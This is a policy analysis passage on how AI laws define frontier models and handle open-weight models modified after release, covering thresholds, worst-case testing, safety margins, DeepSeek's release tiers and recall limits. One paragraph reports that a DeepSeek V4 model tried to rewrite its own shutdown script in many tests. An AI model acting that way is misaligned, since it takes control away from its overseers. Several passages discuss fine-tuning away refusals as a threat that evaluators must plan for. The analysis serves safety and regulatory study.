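Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so, and that a law based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold.

Legislators had already deleted a clause that would have partly met his objection. In May 2024, the bill also covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks of general performance, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would probably have covered the Claude models that set records in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. It would also have covered Model M if Company A's methods were much better than those of 2024.

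The comparison had a strange reference point, because the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, so nobody could have tested another model against a released example from 2024. The clause also concerned general performance, so it could miss a model that was mediocre overall but very good at one dangerous task. And because it was based on what to expect from a model's training, it didn't clearly address tools or scaffolding that someone adds later.

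Critics worried more about the models it would cover. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, they feared that the clause would cover smaller models over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028. By 2028 the clause would cover a model that cost less than $1 million to train.

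The bill's author responded by replacing the clause with the $100 million minimum. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this reversed the purpose of the safeguard, from keeping efficient models in scope in the May text to keeping cheap ones out in the final text.

The critics' objection is much weaker against tests of dangerous capabilities than against tests of general performance. A model does not threaten the public merely because it matches the best chatbot of 2024, but the law ought to cover a cheap model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. The Center for Data Innovation recommends that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly.

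The federal government has begun to use such a test in its voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, a June 2026 executive order calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark is classified, developers will find it harder to train a model to do well or badly on it, but they also won't be able to predict whether their models will qualify. A cyber benchmark will also miss a model whose only dangerous skill is in biology.

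### Light duties below the threshold

The 2023 white paper on frontier AI suggested a buffer below the compute threshold. Developers of open models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold would have some minimal duties, because someone else could train those models past it. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the buffer would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP.

The white paper did not specify the duties, but registration could be one of them. Toner and Fist describe a proposal under which developers would report a model's training compute, data, architecture, test results and security measures to a regulator. Company A would have to register Model M before publishing it, so the regulator would at least know that M existed and who had made it.

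A buffer is easy to apply, but it works only for models that start fairly close to the threshold. Stable Diffusion, at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall outside even the wider buffer, and a small model distilled from a much larger one might too. Any new cutoff also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers split large sums into smaller ones.

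Most models in the buffer would never become dangerous, so the buffer is deliberately overinclusive. This is much less of a problem than it would be if the buffer imposed full frontier duties. In April 2025, about 28 publicly available models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the buffer would apply only to the open ones. Filling in a form costs little compared with the $7 million or more it takes to train such a model. The wider buffer is harder to justify, because it could reach university groups and would cover far more models for each dangerous one.

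### Models that regulators do not yet understand

A definition could also depend on what regulators know. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this an "epistemic element" and traces it to the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make, or once made, in the United States. Any substance not on the list is "new", and a company needs permission to make it. A similar definition for AI would cover unfamiliar models and exclude each one once regulators understood its capabilities and risks.

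This would keep the category small without anyone adjusting a FLOP figure. Its weakness is that a model can be well understood and still dangerous. Regulators might also study Model M for a year, remove it from the category, and have no rule that applies when Company B gives it a new skill, even though they understand only M and not B's version. GLM-5.2 was a poor guide to GLM-5.3 for the same reason.

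California's SB 1047 once included a similar known-safe reference. Under the Legislature's June text, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model no more capable overall than either an uncovered model that clearly lacked dangerous capabilities or another exempt model. Allowing comparison with exempt models added the risk that one mistaken exemption could justify the next. However, the developer had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications, which is more than the 2023 version of the idea required.

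The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before the model existed. Few developers could have honestly justified an exemption on the evidence available before training. A developer without one could still train its model after adopting the bill's full precautions, so the Chamber of Commerce overstated the problem when it complained that a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without the exemption.

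A novelty test alone would cover far too many models, because every experimental model is unfamiliar in some way. It would need a minimum level of compute or capability to exclude student projects, and a rule that a model no longer counts as familiar once someone changes it significantly.

### New uses of a familiar model

Chemicals law can require a new review of a substance already on the EPA's list if someone wants to use it differently. Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016), the EPA can declare by rule that a use is a "significant new use" after weighing all relevant factors, including how much of the substance companies expect to make and how far the use changes people's exposure to it.

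The procedure then has three steps:

1. A company that plans the new use notifies the EPA at least 90 days in advance.
2. The EPA reviews the notice and decides how risky the use is.
3. The company may begin only after the EPA has made its decision and taken any action the law requires.

If the agency finds that the use is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead.

The idea suits foundation models because the trigger is a change in circumstances rather than a property of the original product. A regulator could list changes such as publishing the weights of a hosted model, connecting a model to an automated laboratory, or fine-tuning it on specified kinds of virus data. Model M would come back into scope when Company B proposed one of these changes, even if B used very little compute.

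Such a rule is harder to enforce for models than for chemicals. Making a chemical in quantity takes a plant, suppliers and staff, so an inspector can find the manufacturer. Fine-tuning M takes one graphics card, and a criminal will not send a notice. The trigger would mainly reach companies that change models openly. That would still be useful, because they can publish a dangerous version by accident. A 90-day wait is also long in a field where GLM-5.3 came out about three months after GLM-5.2 and a hobbyist can merge two models in minutes.

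A careless list could cover too much. If it counted "connecting a model to tools" as a new use, thousands of ordinary software companies would have to send notices. The EPA's practice suggests writing narrow rules and correcting them later. After reviewing new data, the EPA (2015) amended its rules for 21 chemicals, allowing some uses without notice and beginning to require notice for others. A list for AI could likewise start with a few changes that plainly increase access to a dangerous capability, and leave out private experiments and routine business tools.

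### Why American agencies update definitions slowly

Most of these options depend on someone keeping a number, a test or a list up to date. American export controls on supercomputers show how this can go wrong. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the controls of the 1990s and early 2000s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

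The agency therefore faced two problems: raising a number, which is routine but slow, and replacing the measure, which is harder. AI rules may need a new measure if training compute becomes a poor guide to danger.

A federal agency that wants to amend a rule normally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments, publish the final rule, and wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. This "notice and comment" process takes from several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. Removing these steps would make it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes.

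Agencies can sometimes move faster by skipping steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived a 30-day waiting period in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the process. The EPA's *Amendment for Expedited Process To Issue Significant New Use Rules* (1995) extended a faster procedure to more kinds of new-use rules. The agency was still issuing such rules in November 2025, according to its *Recent Activities for the New Chemicals Program*, and they took effect 60 days after publication.

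A finished rule may then face a challenge in court. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the court.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" in an energy law included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better. A regulator that worked out how much compute "similar performance" implied in a given year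 could face the same kind of suit.

Congress can avoid much of this trouble by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term. But if the statute lets the agency adjust a compute threshold, a court may not let it switch to a capability test. Very broad authority is also risky under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance.

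States have their own rules on agencies, but a state law can also limit what an agency can change. Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If prices halved, a model could use nearly 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP and stay outside the law. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have covered any more models, because the $100 million minimum would still have applied.

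Legislators could write the updates into the statute instead. The 2023 white paper suggested a FLOP threshold that falls by a formula as models become more efficient, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. The formula would need to depend on when a model was trained, because better training methods make new models more capable for the same compute but do not improve old ones. Otherwise, if the threshold halved from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 in a year, Model M, trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would come into scope although nothing about it had changed.

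### The options compared

The table rates each option by Schuett's criteria for legal definitions. The first two columns of ratings correspond to underinclusion and overinclusion.

| Option | Covers later danger? | Spares harmless models? | Precise? | Understandable? | Practicable? | Flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily modified | Partly | Only with a spending limit | No | Yes | No, needs expert testing | Yes |
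| Derivatives | Only if the original was covered | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Equivalent performance | Partly | Less each year | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Buffer | Partly | No, but duties are light | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Novelty | No, unless familiarity can lapse | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| New use | Yes, for listed changes made openly | With a short list | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, rules are slow |

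No option does well on every criterion, but their weaknesses differ, so they can complement one another. A buffer is cheap to apply and identifies which models the regulator should watch. Tests with a spending limit measure danger more directly, but they are too expensive to run on every model. New-use rules cover changes that nobody made or tried before release.

### A combined clause

Toner and Fist distinguish two ways to build a definition from several criteria. Lawmakers can start with a narrow test and add criteria that bring in more models, or start with a broad one and let companies earn exemptions. Given how badly the limited duty exemption fitted SB 1047, the narrow start looks safer. A short clause might read:

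1. A foundation model is covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the training of every model whose weights it was made from, whoever did it, and counts each training run once.
2. A foundation model is also covered if it reaches the danger level on a test listed by the agency, with its safeguards removed and after up to $1 million of further training and added tools.
3. Anyone who publishes the weights of a foundation model above 10^25 FLOP, counted in the same way, must first register it and report its results on the listed tests.
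4. Anyone who offers other people a registered or covered model with a change listed by the agency must notify the agency first and repeat the tests.
5. Whoever releases a version of a model is responsible for that version.
6. The agency may change these numbers, tests and lists by rule, and may replace training compute with another measure. It must aim to cover models that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and as few others as possible.

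The last paragraph explicitly authorizes the agency to change the measure, and the supercomputer controls show that it may need to do so. The paragraph also states a purpose, so a court can check whether the agency has exceeded its authority.

| Event | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Company A publishes Model M (8 × 10^25 FLOP) | A registers and tests M; M is covered only if it reaches the danger level |
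| Someone removes M's refusals for $200 | No new finding, because A tested M without them |
| Company B publishes a version trained on laboratory data (9.5 × 10^25) | B registers and tests its own version |
| Company C publishes its version (1.1 × 10^26) | Covered, and C is responsible |
| A company sells access to M connected to an automated laboratory | It must notify the agency first, if the agency has listed that change |
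| A developer distils C's version into a small model | Covered only if it reaches the danger level, and it may be too small for registration |
| A criminal fine-tunes M in private | No duty that a criminal would obey |

Company C can no longer argue that someone else did most of the computing. The clause also closes the gap in the chain that is a tenth of the size, where A's and B's models stay below 10^25 FLOP but C's version takes 1.1 × 10^25. C therefore has to register and test its version.

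Distillation remains a weak point. The clause could also count the teacher model's training, but many developers now train on text generated by other models, some of it collected unknowingly from the web, so counting every teacher would bring thousands of harmless models into scope. Relying on the tests is more accurate, but someone has to decide to test a small model that nobody had to register.

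The $1 million limit is a judgment about which attackers matter, and a group with $5 million might succeed where the evaluators failed. A higher limit would cover more models but make every test more expensive. Paragraph 3 makes testing a condition of open release for every model above 10^25 FLOP. On the median forecast, there may be 165 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, including hosted ones. If $1 million tests proved too costly for smaller developers, the agency could start with cheaper tests and require the full ones only after a worrying result.

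The clause can also bring Model M into scope years after its release. If someone invents a better scaffold in 2028 and M reaches the danger level with it, M becomes a covered model even though its weights haven't changed. Company A would then have legal duties for M but no way to withdraw the downloaded copies.

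## What can be done before release, and after a hazard is found?

Company A can do far more about Model M before it publishes the weights than afterwards. Before release, it can test M more thoroughly, delay the release or keep the model on its own servers. If it learns after release that M is dangerous, it can warn people and stop distributing the model, but neither step changes the copies other people already have.

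### Worst-case testing as a condition of release

In worst-case testing, evaluators treat the model as a determined attacker would. A regulator could require it before any capable model's weights go public, in five steps:

1. Decide which attackers to plan for, including their budget, skills and data.
2. Switch off the filters and train away the refusals.
3. Fine-tune the model for each dangerous task and connect it to tools that such attackers could obtain.
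4. Measure the result against a danger line set in advance.
5. Publish the weights only if the result falls short of that line by an agreed margin.

OpenAI did most of this voluntarily with gpt-oss, although it mainly compared the result with another of its own models. Setting the danger threshold in advance and using outside evaluators are both useful because a company that has spent $56 million on training will be tempted to find almost any result acceptable.

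The testing also creates a hazard. If it succeeds, the evaluators have built a version of M that is good at helping with weapons or hacking, and they must protect it from theft. This is a reason to test models at a few well-guarded centres rather than have hundreds of companies each make their own dangerous version.

### How wide the margin should be

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company's safety margin has to allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that understated the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail.

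Suppose M completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks after worst-case fine-tuning, and the danger line is 60%. The evaluators want a margin that will last three years.

| Item | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| M's score after worst-case fine-tuning | 20 |
| Allowance for error in the test | 8 |
| Allowance for better scaffolds | 10 |
| Allowance for a tenfold fall in the price of tokens | 18 |
| Highest score the evaluators expect within three years | 56 |

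The last allowance uses the AI Security Institute's illustration, in which each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 points, so a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) adds about 18. The allowance for scaffolds is a guess, and the gains may overlap or reinforce one another, so the total is rough.

On these figures, M passes because its total is four points below the limit. If the price of tokens later falls another tenfold, the total will rise to 74 and exceed the limit. M's current score could therefore be low enough to allow hosting, with another test due within three years, but too high to allow publishing the weights.

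No capable model would pass if the margin had to cover every future improvement, so the regulator has to choose a period for it to cover. One defensible choice is the time until equally capable open models are likely to exist anyway. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' expected releases to justify its own.

### Hosting a model first

A developer can also run a model on its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Thousands of users will try things the evaluators did not, and the developer can see what they do and fix problems while it still has the only copy. British and American government testers used such a period to examine Kimi K3.

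OpenAI tried a related approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. The company published four versions of increasing size over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, but GPT-2 was far too weak to help with the harms that frontier laws address.

Hosting a model before releasing its weights will not reveal every hazard, because users cannot remove a hosted model's filters or retrain it freely, and an attacker who knows the weights are coming has good reason to wait for them. The hosted period also has to be long enough for serious testing. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests of its own.

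### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek adopted several of these ideas in a 12-page summary of its risk policy, published on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek puts each model into one of three tiers for each risk area. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosting a model and publishing its weights now need separate approvals.

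| Tier | Position in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how near the model is to a "red line", risk mitigation, testing without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or above them | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line |

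Rating each area separately avoids the mistake in the known-safe reference rule, which relies on overall performance. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek also prioritizes mitigations that still work after release. Leaving hazardous documents out of the training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's own servers would not.

The L1 tier is the weakest part of the policy. A model qualifies if a stronger open model exists, whether or not that stronger model is safe. GLM-5.3 can already build complete software attacks, so a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 for cyberattacks. The capability limit for L1 also rises whenever anyone publishes a better open model. According to 程, DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The cumulative figure could show when a series of small increases in risk adds up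 to a large one.

According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek runs the test without guardrails by switching off the protections around its service and testing the model again. This is less severe than the test's name suggests, because an attacker with the weights can also train away the model's refusals.

Even so, removing a provider's guardrails can change test results a great deal. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to evaluate one of its V4 models. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads such a model gets it without the guardrails.

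Outsiders will have trouble checking how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy, because the company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of the safety margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams that include safety, law and product, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Outside experts join when the company thinks it necessary. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The first real test of the policy will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model and a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

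### When to test a released model again

A sample safety framework by METR (2025) includes trigger points for new evaluations during deployment as well as development. Some triggers call for a full evaluation and others for a lighter one. For a model like M, useful triggers would include these:

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of tool | M can do things it could only describe before | Dangerous tasks that the tool makes easier |
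| A better elicitation method | The first evaluation may have understated M's abilities | The tasks M narrowly failed |
| A serious incident or near miss | Someone found a route the evaluators missed | The same attack, with variations |
| A popular derivative | Its maker may have added a skill | The derivative, on subjects its new training data covered |
| A fixed period without any of these | Small improvements accumulate | A short standard set of tasks |

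New tools and prompting tricks appear every week, so running a full evaluation each time would be impractical. A developer could run a quick check first, and a full evaluation only once improvements had used up half of the original margin between the model's score and the danger line. M started at 20% with a danger line of 60%, so the full evaluation would begin at 40%. If a new scaffold raised M's score to 31%, Company A would record the result and carry on. If the next one raised it to 42%, A would have to evaluate M fully. Half is arbitrary, but it leaves time to act, and a threshold chosen in advance is harder to dismiss later.

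Developers may prefer not to look for evidence that a model they have already released is dangerous. A public body such as the AI Security Institute could instead try each promising method on a few widely used models. If the models' scores rose sharply, the body could announce a trigger for every developer with a similar model.

### Reporting duties in the EU Code

Before release, a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples resemble the triggers above: further training, new tools, more computing per answer, serious incidents, and outside research that casts doubt on earlier tests. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment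 before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Signatories also have to monitor released models. They can collect user complaints, pay people who find flaws, watch public forums and software repositories, and give independent evaluators free access. Company A could do most of this for Model M, but it couldn't see what people do with M on their own machines.

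When a signatory learns that its model may have been involved in a serious incident, it has a deadline for the first report.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

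These deadlines are strict, but they start only when the company knows of the possible link. The investigators of the ransomware attack on British schools never found out which model, if any, the attackers had used. If it had been a downloaded copy of M, Company A would have had nothing to report.

Signing the Code is optional. Meta, which had published some of the most widely used open-weight models, declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign must still report serious incidents under the AI Act and show in some other way that it meets its duties.

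### Why a recall fails once copies spread

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

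A hosted model is easy to recall. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched off both models for all customers worldwide. This stopped foreign access, but it was a very blunt measure because it also cut off Americans who were entitled to use the models.

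Nothing similar is possible for Model M. If people have downloaded it 200,000 times and delete 99.9% of the copies on request, 200 copies remain, and anyone who has one can put M back online. People who want to misuse M will be among those who keep their copies. Criminals might even learn from a public recall which model to look for. Company A could have built in a check that disables M after a certain date, but anyone running M on their own machine can remove the check.

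The next table compares these cases with a third, in which customers upload their own training data to fine-tune a hosted model, but the developer keeps the weights.

| Measure | Hosted model | Hosted model with customer fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing before release | Works | Works | Works, and there is no second chance |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work, though people get around some | Work if the developer keeps them outside the model | Any user can remove them |
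| Screening new training data | Not needed | Catches obvious cases | Impossible |
| Logs and account bans | Work | Work | None |
| Testing again after a trigger | Works, and can lead to a fix | Works, but each customer's version may differ | Produces a warning only |
| Better refusals in an update | Reach everyone | Reach everyone after retraining | Reach people who choose to update |
| Withdrawal | Works | Works | Stops new downloads from official sources |
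| Recall | Works | Works | Fails |

Letting customers fine-tune a model is risky because a few training examples can be enough to remove its refusals. It is still safer than releasing the weights, because the developer can test the fine-tuned version and refuse to run it.

It is still worth ordering a developer to withdraw downloadable weights. Law-abiding companies will stop building products on the model, and its makers can no longer advertise it. Some casual offenders won't bother to search for a copy, but a withdrawal would not stop a state or a well-organised criminal group.

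### What hosts, cloud providers and export controls can do

Websites that distribute models can remove the original weights and the derivatives people made for abuse. They could also ask for a verified name before letting someone download the most hazardous files, so that they could warn everyone who had downloaded one. A small change to one weight makes a different file, which an automatic search for exact copies would miss, so the sites also need people to check reports.

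Many people who use open models pay a company to run them instead of downloading them. That company can add filters, keep logs and close accounts. The hacker whom Unit 42 studied also relied on a hosted service. A regulator who asked the main commercial hosts to stop running a dangerous model would affect many of its users, including some criminals.

Pressure on commercial hosts can make the largest models much harder to use, but it has almost no effect on small ones. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs seven chips. A model with eight billion parameters needs only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and runs on one good gaming card.

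Cloud providers could look for dangerous fine-tuning on the chips they rent out. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a $1 million fine-tuning run would use about 750 A100 chips for ten weeks, which a provider would certainly notice. A $200 run uses one chip for about a week and a half and looks like thousands of ordinary jobs, and the attacker may not need to rent a chip at all. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. Such checks are suited to detecting expensive attempts to add an ability, but they are nearly useless against cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

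Export controls have a similar limit. American rules generally don't apply to published software. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Khawam argues that controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips and access to large computing clusters are obvious candidates, because people still need them to run or retrain the biggest models.

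An American licence cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models and urge policymakers, before they act, to find out in detail how people use them. This is good advice for anyone planning to withdraw a model, because withdrawal might disrupt hospitals and small firms that depend on the model while barely affecting the people who misuse it.

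### Lessons from drugs and medical devices

Medicines regulators have long accepted that testing before approval will miss some dangers. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a certain serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean about 1,000 cases among a million patients. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, even without proof that the drug caused them.

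The painkiller Vioxx is an example of this process, which can take years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999. In 2004 the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it worldwide after a trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes in people who took it for more than 18 months.

AI regulators could borrow drug regulation's low standard of proof for reports and its power to order new studies. But drug monitoring relies on patients and doctors who want to report bad reactions, while criminals hide their use of a model. It also learns from many separate injuries, and society can't wait for several biological attacks before it sees a pattern. Recalling a model would be harder too. Pharmacies could send back their stock of Vioxx and patients couldn't make more at home, but anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it. New tools and techniques can also make a model more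 capable after release, whereas a pill doesn't get stronger after it is sold.

The FDA's approved change plans for AI medical devices have a different purpose, which is to let manufacturers improve a product without a new review each time. Congress authorised them in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes. For example, a company could retrain its tumour-detection software on images from a new scanner, provided the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

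Company A could write such a plan for a hosted version of M. The company might list a longer memory and two new tools, and commit to repeating its dangerous-capability tests before introducing each. This would reduce delays and give the regulator advance notice of the changes.

The plans work for devices because a tumour detector has one job, and people agree on what counts as doing it worse. M can do many jobs, and an improvement in its general skill may itself make it dangerous. A plan also covers only changes that its author controls, so A's plan would not bind Company B. Under a separate rule in American device law, an outside firm that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use becomes a "remanufacturer", with duties of its own. A similar rule would suit B better than the European one-third test, because it would depend on what the change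 does and not on how much computing it took.

### Do companies test their released models again?

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None was Chinese, although Chinese companies were publishing many of the most capable open-weight models. That month, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model. A company that does not test before release is unlikely to have a programme for testing afterwards, so DeepSeek's new policy is a real change if the company follows it.

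Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new evaluations every three months to account for progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. In 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one set three days late, and that its models might have scored slightly higher on some tests with standard techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. These failures were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the second shows that even a willing company can miss easy gains in elicitation.

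Outsiders do most of the visible retesting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an outside evaluation of GLM-5.2, which found the model far behind the leaders in safety. The AI Security Institute's work on token budgets also showed that models already on the market could do more than standard tests had suggested. Developers usually move on to the next model instead. This is often reasonable for a hosted model, since the company will soon retire the old version. But people can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely, and it is hard to find public examples of a developer fully re-evaluating an old open-weight model because someone had invented a better scaffold.

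### Can small modifiers afford it?

A developer who fine-tunes M for $200 cannot spend $1 million on worst-case testing. If everyone who modified a model had to do this testing, most would stop, and only large companies could adapt open models. That would give up much of the benefit of openness to catch a few dangerous versions. This objection defeats a general duty to test, but it is much weaker against a duty limited to listed changes, such as training on certain kinds of virus data. Under the limited duty, someone who adapts M to answer questions about a furniture shop would not have to test it.

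If Company A has tested M without its refusals and published the test software and scores, Company B needs to test only what its own training might have changed. The AI Security Institute paid an average of about $10 for a long run on a cyber task. At that price, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100, which is less than 0.1% of the $10.5 million B spent on fine-tuning but far too much for most hobbyists.

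Biological risks are harder to test for because the most informative tests need specialists, and the questions and answers can themselves be hazardous, so evaluators shouldn't give them to every small company that asks. A public testing centre could run the tests for free or for a modest fee. It would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that long waits didn't amount to an unofficial ban. It would also have to turn some people away, because an attacker could submit one version of a model after another to find out which training worked best.

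## Should regulators accept the gap and regulate something else?

Any wider frontier definition would make some developers of harmless models pay for tests, and it wouldn't stop a criminal who already has a copy of the weights. Many investors, lawyers and researchers would therefore keep the definition narrow, or do without one, and deal with later harms through other rules, though they disagree about which ones.

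### Punish the people who misuse models

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a neighbour with one, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Perault, who writes for the venture capital firm a16z, argues that laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already apply to people who use AI, and that governments should train prosecutors to handle such cases. Perault also argues that rules on development would mainly burden startups, which can't afford dozens of lawyers.

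The argument works best for abilities with both good and bad uses. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), points out that a model's creator cannot prevent every misuse, just as a web browser's developer cannot. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of fake reviews. A model cannot distinguish an honest customer who wants help with a review from a spammer, so the US Federal Trade Commission banned fake reviews instead of regulating the makers of foundation models.

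A rule about conduct also avoids the problem of changes after release. If someone breaks into a hospital's network with Company C's version of Model M, the crime is the same regardless of how much compute went into the model or who fine-tuned it. The same is true of making sexual deepfakes.

Punishing misuse comes after the harm, and it deters only people who expect to be caught. State-sponsored hackers are usually beyond the reach of a victim's courts, and punishment can't make up for a pandemic. Comparing AI to a hammer also overlooks tools that can kill many people in a single misuse. Governments restrict who can make and sell explosives for that reason. Some risks don't come from the user. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that rules on use make little sense against a system that might defraud its own users.

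They also warn that such rules can apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, a company might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good objection to imposing duties on every user, but a weaker one to Perault's plan, which would punish only harmful conduct. Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for more than punishment, including a national standard on model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks.

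### Regulate large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models or uses. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one, though they would accept a different figure. They expect such a test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their technology.

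Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved by reasoning longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold also raises questions that a spending test avoids. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether a failed training run counts and how to treat a model that keeps learning while people use it, and each state could decide differently.

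Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Similarly, rules for a whole AI company can cover a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff, or two models that are dangerous only together.

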